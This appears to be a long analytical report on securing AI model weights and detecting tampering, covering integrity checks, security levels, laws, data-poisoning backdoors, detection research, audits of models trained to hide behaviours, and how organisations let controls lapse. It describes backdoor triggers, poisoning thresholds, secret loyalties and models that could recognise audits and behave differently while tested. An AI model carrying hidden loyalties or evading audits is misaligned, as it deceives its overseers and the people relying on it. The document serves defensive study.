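A signed model can sit safely in storage while the servers run something else, so the developer has to check the copies in use. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this periodically, but infrequent checks can miss brief changes. If the developer checks once a day at a random moment, an intruder who swaps the weights for an hour has about a 96% chance of escaping the check. Checking the hash whenever a server loads the model can catch weights that were swapped before loading, but an intruder might still alter them in the server's memory afterwards.

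Software on the server usually calculates the hash, and an intruder who controls the server could make that software report the hash the developer expects. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore prefer the hash to come through a hardware-enforced channel. Thiergart and colleagues describe how the specialised chips that run AI models could provide evidence of this kind. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses at startup to sign a report of the software it has loaded. A distant computer can verify the report without relying on the server in between. The chip would also run only programs with a valid signature.

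Current commercial chips offer only some of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and that manufacturers don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. New security features take years to reach a chip, so a developer that wants them in 2030 needs to talk to its suppliers now.

Even a perfect check of the weights would miss a change to the system prompt. The developer would also have to sign the prompt and templates, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving users proof of which model and prompt they are using. This seems well worth doing because prompts are so easy to alter.

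### Logs and people

Every step so far has produced records, and an intruder will want to remove the incriminating ones. A common defence is to include a hash of the previous entry in each log entry. Anyone who edits an old entry then has to recalculate every later one, and a copy of the latest hash held outside the company will expose the change. However, the log contains only what the monitoring software detected, so an administrator who switches the software off first may leave only a suspicious gap.

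All these controls depend on the people who run them. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting, from basic background checks to interviews with employees and their referees. People in the top tier would have to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and at least one person from that tier would have to take part in any operation on the weights. Security, legal and personnel staff would work together on an insider-threat programme that watches for unusual behaviour after hiring. Including personnel staff makes sense because, according to NIST's catalogue, there is good evidence that quarrels with colleagues and other signs of discontent often precede some kinds of insider crime.

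Private companies cannot investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government security clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough against a determined state. Vetting also works badly against someone who was honest when hired and changed his mind years later.

### RAND's five levels

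The best-known guide for deciding how much of this to do is RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights from theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels, each including all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers that it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the most trivial | Multi-factor authentication, basic staff training |
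| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Secure software-development standards, logs of sensitive interactions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorisation, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Protection of logs in hardware, a strict list of permitted programs, four independent layers |
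| 5 | The most capable states, on most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND warns that level 2 doesn't address insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks to a company at that level. It also said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a group that hopes to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, in a form that a developer could switch on within six months.

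Adding independent layers can greatly reduce the chance that an unauthorised change succeeds. Suppose a developer faces one serious attempt a year, and each layer independently stops 70% of attempts. Two layers would let through 9% of attempts, four would let through 0.8%, and eight would let through less than 0.01%, well below the yearly target of about 0.105% set earlier. To meet that target with only four layers, each would have to stop 82% of attempts.

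The engineers' case rests mainly on this calculation but, like the earlier one about copies, it assumes failures are independent. An attacker who took over an administrator's account that could switch off every layer would get past all eight at once. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough to stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

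A security scheme designed to prevent theft also helps protect integrity, because thieves and saboteurs both need access and may both need to run their own programs. Multi-party authorisation, vetting and lists of permitted programs obstruct them equally. At level 3, RAND also calls for frequently comparing the company's systems with an approved configuration, which is in effect an integrity check.

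Measures aimed at copying are much less useful against unauthorised changes. RAND recommends that staff use the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy, but retraining software has to be able to change them. Shielding a building against stray radio signals stops eavesdroppers but doesn't prevent a corrupt engineer inside from altering a model. RAND's security levels also concentrate on weights, so a company could meet many of them while leaving its system prompt poorly guarded.

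RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has since extended RAND's approach from weights to research methods. It proposes another five levels, but again focuses on disclosure. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to add integrity protections to the top three of RAND's original levels. At the lowest of those three, a developer would have to withstand about ten experienced attackers with $1 million, and at the next, about 100 people with $10 million. Thiergart and colleagues include integrity among their aims, but their building requirements depend on whether a developer is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage.

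### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logging. It also says OpenAI screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity inside the company, and hires outsiders to test its defences. The document names integrity as an aim, but its list of measures, which OpenAI says is incomplete, doesn't mention signing the weights or comparing the served copy with a reference hash.

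In August 2026 OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. Later that month OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was improving its collection of security logs and cutting back standing privileges, which let staff or software use sensitive systems at any time without a new request. These are sensible measures against tampering, though OpenAI adopted them mainly to contain its own models.

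Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls to make its model weights harder to steal, including two-person authorisation for access to the weights and a list of programs that staff computers may run. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's levels for its security recommendations, so it shares their emphasis on theft.

These are the companies' own accounts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, cautions that written commitments may not reflect what a company does. It scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria covering risk management in general, and the median score was 18%. The scores rate the documents rather than the companies' security, so a company could be more or less safe than its score suggests. A later section examines how well companies have kept their promises.

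### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing their cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording is unusually direct because it explicitly covers modification as well as theft, and insiders as well as outsiders. The framework must also cover risks from developers' own use of their models, including "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has substantially identical text, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

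Both laws require developers to describe their controls in a plan and then follow it. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. SaferAI's researchers report that a developer in California can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own plan, though it remains unclear what would count as a breach. A company can therefore keep its risk of penalties low by promising little.

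The California wording also covers only unreleased weights, which leaves out system prompts and models already released. Developers must report some serious incidents within 15 days, but an unauthorised modification of the weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that found a secret political slant in its model might not have to report it under that provision.

The European Union comes closer to requiring developers to meet a standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and the accompanying Code of Practice tells them how they can comply. Those that sign the Code must guard against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". The Code lists specific measures, such as background checks on people who can read or write unreleased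 weights, but allows alternatives that achieve the same objective.

The word "adequate" is open to interpretation. The Code's general security commitment concerns risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Unauthorised access would presumably cover an intruder who changes the weights. It less clearly covers an employee who misuses authorised access. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, but Delaney and colleagues note that other developers of such models must still show that they comply with the Act.

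### The price

Proponents of these controls acknowledge their drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne say that many impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. Full provenance records would add the storage problem described earlier. OpenAI says its new security requirements have been very costly and have delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring its models requires additional computing power equal to about 20% of the computation being monitored.

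Stricter schemes would make it harder to train and serve models. Thiergart and colleagues limit how much data can leave an enclave over the network and confine each enclave to one building, so large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted disks. They admit this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which some developers may need to do as their models grow. RAND says level 5 means putting security ahead of keeping a service running, and that further research is needed before a developer could serve a model to the public at that level. A company could accept these limits for a model it uses only internally, but would find them very hard to accept for its main product.

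Secrecy inside the company has different drawbacks. If each team knows only its own part of the data filters, an insider will find it harder to defeat them all, but Banerjee and Aarne concede that the filters may be worse. They add that this secrecy concentrates power among the few researchers who understand the whole system. Similarly, cutting the number of people who can change the training software from 40 to ten makes a conspiracy of two much less likely, but if two did conspire, only eight colleagues would be in a position to notice.

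## The case that tampering can hide in what a model has learned

A developer can release a compromised model even if all of these controls work as intended. Reviewers may approve the training software, the build system may sign it and every hash may match, while the approved data contains a few hundred documents that teach the model something the developer doesn't know about. A correct hash shows only that the file is the approved one, and nobody can find what those documents taught the model by reading its weights.

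In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers train a small model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and train the model to agree with the user instead. The finished model names Lima as the capital of Peru, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" it agrees with a user who suggests Quito. It still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as without the backdoor, so testing its accuracy on them would not expose the tampering.

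Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to find it by chance. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has around 100,000 of them. That allows about 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Ordinary software has a similar problem, which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into machine code that computers run. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The login program's source code would show no sign of this, but a careful reader might notice the alteration in the compiler's source code. Thompson's solution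 was to make the compiler also detect when it was compiling a new copy of itself, and insert both alterations into that copy. He could then delete them from the source code. Engineers could read every line, recompile everything and still end up with a compromised login program.

The best-known reply is diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler published in 2005 and described more fully in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Suppose an engineer suspects her compiler. She compiles its source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting program should do the same job as the suspect compiler, though its machine code will differ because the two compilers write machine code differently. She then uses this new program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler came from that source code, the second result should match the suspect compiler exactly. If somebody has hidden an addition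 in the suspect compiler, the files will differ. The unrelated compiler may have flaws of its own, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed a trap deliberately placed in another.

Training a model is roughly like compiling a program, with the data and training software as the source code and the weights as the machine code. The cost and rounding problems that make it hard to repeat a large training run exactly therefore also make it hard to apply Wheeler's method to a model.

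A bigger obstacle is checking the training data, which is a model's equivalent of source code. A match in Wheeler's test proves that a program came from its source code, but people still have to read that code to see whether it is harmless, and nobody can read trillions of words of training data. Wheeler's approach could therefore expose an intruder who edited the weights halfway through training, but not one who planted a web page in the data, because a model retrained on the same data would learn from that page too.

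The self-copying part of Thompson's trick has a closer parallel in how developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on a secret loyalty this way. The text might look harmless, because in an effect called subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with that trait. Banerjee and Aarne note that this happens only if both models derive from the same base model. A developer could therefore block this route by having an unrelated model write the text, which resembles Wheeler's idea of using an unrelated compiler.

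Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work. This would help less if all the developers had collected the same poisoned web pages.

### How few documents it takes

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models that would be an enormous amount of text, so a model's size seemed to offer some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the smaller models and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

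The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but this dilution did not protect it.

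Souly and colleagues found much the same with two other backdoors. One made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. The other, planted in the later stages of training, made a model with eight billion weights comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For this second backdoor, they needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

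The result may not extend to frontier models, for several reasons. The largest frontier models are many times bigger than any model in the experiment. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour that is probably easy to teach, whereas teaching a model to insert subtle security flaws into computer code might take many more examples. Developers also train a model a good deal further before release, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive this. When they trained the language-switching models on more clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack from planted document to released product.

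There is one report of an attack on a widely used model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek later used it to train its R1 model, and the text let users get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so this is largely his own account. The evidence as a whole gives good reason to doubt that size protects a model, but weaker reason to think that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model.

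### Filtering out the poison

A developer could try to remove poisoned documents before training. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate its filter would have to be. They imagine a model with five trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 250 documents averaging 1,150 tokens are enough to create a backdoor. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, one document in a thousand gets through, so an attacker has to plant about 250,000 documents to get 250 through.

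| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must plant | Tokens | Share of all training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.29 million | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 290 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

Souly and colleagues report a higher average length for their documents, 1,680 tokens, which would raise the figure for the 99.9% filter to 420 million tokens without changing the number of documents. Either amount seems within a state's reach. They cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate about 0.27% of one representative public dataset through Wikipedia alone.

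The arithmetic assumes that each document has a separate chance of getting past the filter, but similar documents could be caught or missed together. A quarter of a million similar documents would be conspicuous, and a filter that recognised one would probably catch nearly all of them. However, an attacker who found a style of writing that the filter always missed would need only the original 250.

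Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never discards a clean document. At the average document length they use, 100 trillion tokens would be about 87 billion documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would discard 87 million, which the developer could easily spare. But only about one in 350 flagged documents would be poisoned, so staff reviewing the discards would have trouble detecting an attack. A filter that flagged 10% of clean documents would discard data the developer wanted, and Banerjee and Aarne expect even fairly good filters to make models less capable.

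Some newer attacks are hard to detect by filtering the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe one called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI model acting as a judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, called an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. The model learns both by generalising from examples that look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting either attack in the data, so a developer has to examine the trained model as well.

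### What cryptographers have proved

Examining the model could also fail to reveal tampering, and cryptographers have proved that in some cases it must. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as adjusting the last digits of the amount.

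The first of their two main results covers auditors who can send the classifier inputs and see its answers but cannot look inside. The company can plant a backdoor in any classifier such that these auditors could not feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions give different answers. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which developers also assume when they sign their models.

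The second result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one, even when the auditors have the weights and the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of network whose features come from random numbers, and it assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers.

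"Undetectable" therefore means that, if those assumptions hold, detection would take an impractical amount of computation. It doesn't mean that every backdoor is undetectable, and the stronger result has little bearing on today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof applies to networks with a single layer whose weights follow a known random distribution. Nobody has a formula for how a trained language model's weights should be distributed, so there is no clean standard to compare them with. Later work has extended the result to language models using a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which remains impractical.

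Theorists are moving beyond toy networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses networks with many layers and aims for a stronger guarantee that would hold even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. A developer planning for several decades would be unwise to assume that strong undetectability will stay confined to toy networks.

The second result also exposes a weakness in the repeatable training described earlier. If an auditor reran part of a training run with random numbers that a dishonest trainer had chosen, the rerun would reproduce the backdoor and the hashes would match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that no single party can control them. This would cost very little compared with the training, but the auditor would still have to verify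 that the trainer used those numbers.

Poisoning the training data seems to give an attacker less power than controlling the training. Goldwasser and colleagues thought in 2022 that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about attackers who use only labelled examples to teach a model which inputs should set off a backdoor. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule just as well. If the attacker's backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs, the defender can expect to match those rates. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model, so the backdoor wouldn't work. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven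 to nine billion weights agreed with the proof.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. Investigators may find plenty in the logs after an incident, but before one they may have none, even if they have the weights. The proof also doesn't cover an insider who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

### A government's attempt at detection

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 and spent several years trying to detect backdoors without knowing their triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. NIST and other testers built collections of clean and backdoored models. Teams from universities and companies submitted detection software, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen.

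The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the team had similar clean models to compare against. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to find an input that would produce it. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

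In a round on language models that began in April 2024, four teams' detectors achieved a perfect score of 1.0. The score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. But every backdoor in that round worked at least 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and fell to about 0.5 in the worst case. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the drop was typically less than 0.05.

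Weak backdoors matter because an attacker can often try more than once. If a backdoor works only 20% of the time, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake such a shortcut for a deliberate backdoor. Suppose that 1% of finished models contain a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would raise 585 alarms, of which 495 would be false. A clean result would be more informative, because only 10 of the 9,415 models that passed, or about 0.11%, would have a backdoor. That is close to the limit of 0.105% set earlier for each year or each new release. But this result depends on the scanner catching 90% of backdoors built by people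 trying to evade it, and TrojAI's detectors often adapted too closely to the models their teams had developed them on.

Reese and colleagues say the programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion weights. They describe large language models as a "security crisis", because these models have so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They still recommend testing models before critical use and checking where the data and the models came from.

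### Scanners and comparisons

Trigger in the Haystack, a 2026 scanner for language models by Bullwinkel and colleagues, has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it has memorised some of its poisoned training examples and will reproduce them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested this premise on a model with a backdoor involving Harry Potter. Of the 512 passages the model generated, one was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have set it off. The test covered only one model, and its trigger was an obsessive tone rather than a fixed phrase. The premise may hold up better for phrases, which are easier to memorise.

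Other detectors check individual prompts. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents one called UNMASK, for a less common type of language model that fills in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK sets its alarm threshold using 50 clean prompts and aims for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Rates on clean models were low in tests on another 50 prompts per setting, but with so few prompts, the true rate could be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence, even if none of them raised an alarm. At a rate of 5%, a public service that handled 100 million messages a day would flag five million harmless ones, so a developer would need a much lower rate or an easy way to check alarms.

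Comparing the same model before and after a stage of training can narrow the search, because it isolates what that stage changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* claims that the trigger can be identified by examining the weights after such a stage. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that fairly simple comparisons could reveal what some models had learned in a narrow round of later training. This is a strong reason for a developer to keep signed checkpoints from every stage.

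The comparison needs an earlier version that is known to be clean. If the poison was in the web pages used at the start of training, every usable checkpoint may already contain the backdoor. Such a backdoor may also be hard to separate from the model's ordinary abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 24 billion weights in which a trigger, planted during the first stage of training, switched the output to another language. They identified the ten internal components most involved in recognising the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, between three and six components were on both lists. The backdoor had taken over existing components, so an inspector looking for a separate one might not find it. Lasnier and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that defenders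 could concentrate on the components a backdoor is likely to use.

### Auditing exercises

An audit is broader than a scan, because the auditors don't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, getting high scores from the automated systems that rated its answers in training, even where those systems were wrong. They then asked four teams who knew nothing about this to investigate the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

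The exercise shows that skilled people with full access can uncover a hidden objective, but it involved only one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It uses 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country, and trained not to confess it. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

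| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that had the target write the user's side of the exchange | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that supplied the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus an attempt to push the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

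Results varied widely around the averages. With conversation alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but found a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When the agent also had summaries of automated stress tests, it found the deference in 41 audits and the concern for animals in only 37. A developer would therefore detect more by combining different kinds of audit than by repeating the same one.

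Audit success also depended on how the model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of audits when the models had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less when they had learned from examples of the behaviour itself, and hardly at all when those models had also gone through the stronger training against confession. An attacker would presumably choose the method that is harder to detect.

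Every model in the test had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so these figures don't show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger one might do better, though stronger targets might also be better at hiding their behaviour.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that auditors need to look inside a model, since testing from outside is unlikely to uncover a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, got their best results by testing from outside. Both could be right, because many of the behaviours in AuditBench, such as flattery, appear in ordinary use. A backdoor that waits for a secret phrase stays hidden until someone uses the phrase, so an auditor who can only converse with the model has little chance of finding it.

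### Secret loyalties

The most damaging thing an attacker could hide in a model may be a secret loyalty, which could be to a foreign state or to someone powerful inside the company. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that researchers can already train trial versions of such loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors without access to the weights have failed to detect them. It also cites a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

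The paper calls the threat addressable because a secret loyalty, unlike most other hidden flaws, has to favour somebody in particular. Auditors could therefore list plausible beneficiaries, including governments, rival companies and the developer's own executives. A list of a few hundred names is far easier to work through than 10¹⁵ possible phrases. Auditors could give the model matching tasks that differ only in whose interests are at stake, and could also look inside the model for signs that it gives one name a special role in its decisions.

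This approach should work best on a loyalty that always affects the model's behaviour. If the loyalty stays dormant until the model sees a password, auditors could test the right name and still find nothing. A model that can pursue someone's interests over many conversations might also recognise the matching tasks as a test and behave impartially until it was over.

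## The case that organisations let their controls lapse

An audit for secret loyalties, like every control described so far, protects a model only while people keep carrying it out properly. A developer's written rules can require the same checks for thirty years while its staff do a little less of the checking each year. Safety researchers have studied this decline in ferries, spacecraft and nuclear sites, and offer three main explanations.

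### How a check disappears

Suppose an AI developer requires an engineer to compare the hash of the model on its servers with the signed record before every release, and the comparison takes 40 minutes. One busy afternoon, an engineer starts the release while the comparison is still running. Nothing bad happens and customers get the new version sooner, so her colleagues start doing the same. A year later, they run the comparison only for major releases, even though the rule hasn't changed and no manager agreed to drop it.

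The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, attributed this kind of drift to two pressures. Managers want work to cost less, and staff want it to take less effort. People vary how they work from day to day, so they keep discovering shortcuts, and both pressures encourage them to keep these. Work moves towards the edge of what is safe, and eventually somebody may cross it. Safety campaigns counter this drift, but Rasmussen thought they worked only while they lasted.

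He expected layered defences to decay in this way because someone who skips one of several checks sees no ill effect. The safety of skipping it depends on which checks other teams have skipped, and she usually can't see that. One of his examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Managers, planners and crew were each trying to do their own part of the work cheaply, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

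This weakens the earlier calculation about layers. If staff let four of the eight layers lapse, more than a hundred times as many attempts get through, and nobody would notice any difference on an ordinary day.

Rasmussen drew heavily on accident investigations, so his work doesn't show how many organisations faced the same pressures but kept up their checks. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, but that shows only that the theory is coherent.

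The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different mechanism when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers investigated and tried fixes such as heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. Reviewers compared the latest damage with what had been accepted at the previous review, so they gradually accepted more of it.

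Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It doesn't require anyone to break a rule. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes her conclusion that there was "no intentional managerial wrongdoing, no rule violations, no conspiracy". According to the article, NASA later came to accept damage to the shuttle's heat shield in much the same way, before the loss of Columbia in 2003.

An AI developer might gradually stop tracing every gap in its server logs. The first time a minute of records is missing, engineers spend two days investigating and find that a program had restarted. After twenty harmless cases, they stop investigating gaps of under a minute. Then somebody reviews a gap of three minutes, notes that it is only slightly longer than the ones the team already accepts, and closes the case. The team would now miss an intruder who switched off logging for three minutes.

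### When more checkers check less

Adding another person, the usual response to a missed check, may not make the check more reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned against it in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when the United States was hurrying to put more guards on its nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Engineers add spare parts to a machine because the parts fail separately. But guards know about one another, and a guard who expects colleagues to catch an intruder may watch less carefully. Sagan called this social shirking.

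Code review can fail in the same way. If three engineers must approve each change to the training software, the second may skim it because a third will read it, and the third may assume that the first two already have. The records then show three approvals, although nobody has read the change closely. Don Norman suspected something similar in the case of NASA's Genesis spacecraft (*With safety and security, more can be less*, 2004). More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but it crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down.

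Matthew Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed how much Sagan's conclusion depends on the size of the effect. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried versions in which each extra guard lowers it by 15%, or by 5%, of its current level. The table applies the three versions to people reviewing a malicious change, and assumes that one careful reader is enough to stop it.

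| Reviewers | Each loses 15 points per extra reviewer | Each loses 15% of the remainder | Each loses 5% of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second reviewer helps in every version, but a sixth might not help, or might do harm. Bunn thought Sagan's version the less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, but he knew of no public data on how strong the tendency to shirk is. He also noted that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks.

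Hiring more people can also bring in more traitors. Bunn and Sagan's later *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. When Navid Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force in *How a System Backfires*, infiltration made extra hiring counterproductive, and shirking worsened the effect. However, he based the simulation mostly on Sagan's own hypotheses, so it is not independent evidence for them.

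Sagan's other concern was that people take more risks when they trust a backup. He thought this explained Challenger better than Vaughan's account did. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his description of how four senior managers at the booster manufacturer first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second O-ring. But the cold had stiffened both rings. An engineer who skips a hash comparison because the evaluators will test the model anyway takes the same kind of risk.

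### Six warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The Air Force was moving old missiles to Barksdale in racks of six after removing their warheads, and everyone involved thought these six were unarmed.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how it happened. Staff at Minot had chosen two racks to send, then decided to swap one for a rack whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews worked from each day. Those documents still listed the original rack, and nobody had removed its warheads.

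Four groups should have caught the mistake, but none checked properly: the crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the bomber's own crew. If each group had independently missed an armed missile one time in twenty, all four would have missed it only about once in 160,000 loads. The checks weren't independent, because each group could assume that the one before it had looked. The convoy crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

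The Board traced the failure to practices that had slipped over many years. The check inside the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes and been finished before any other work began, but the convoy crew had got into the habit of attaching the trailer at the same time. This closely matches Rasmussen's account. Crews had once marked unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 Minot was using a single sheet of paper. The Board found no written order describing the markings, so this safeguard had apparently always depended on custom.

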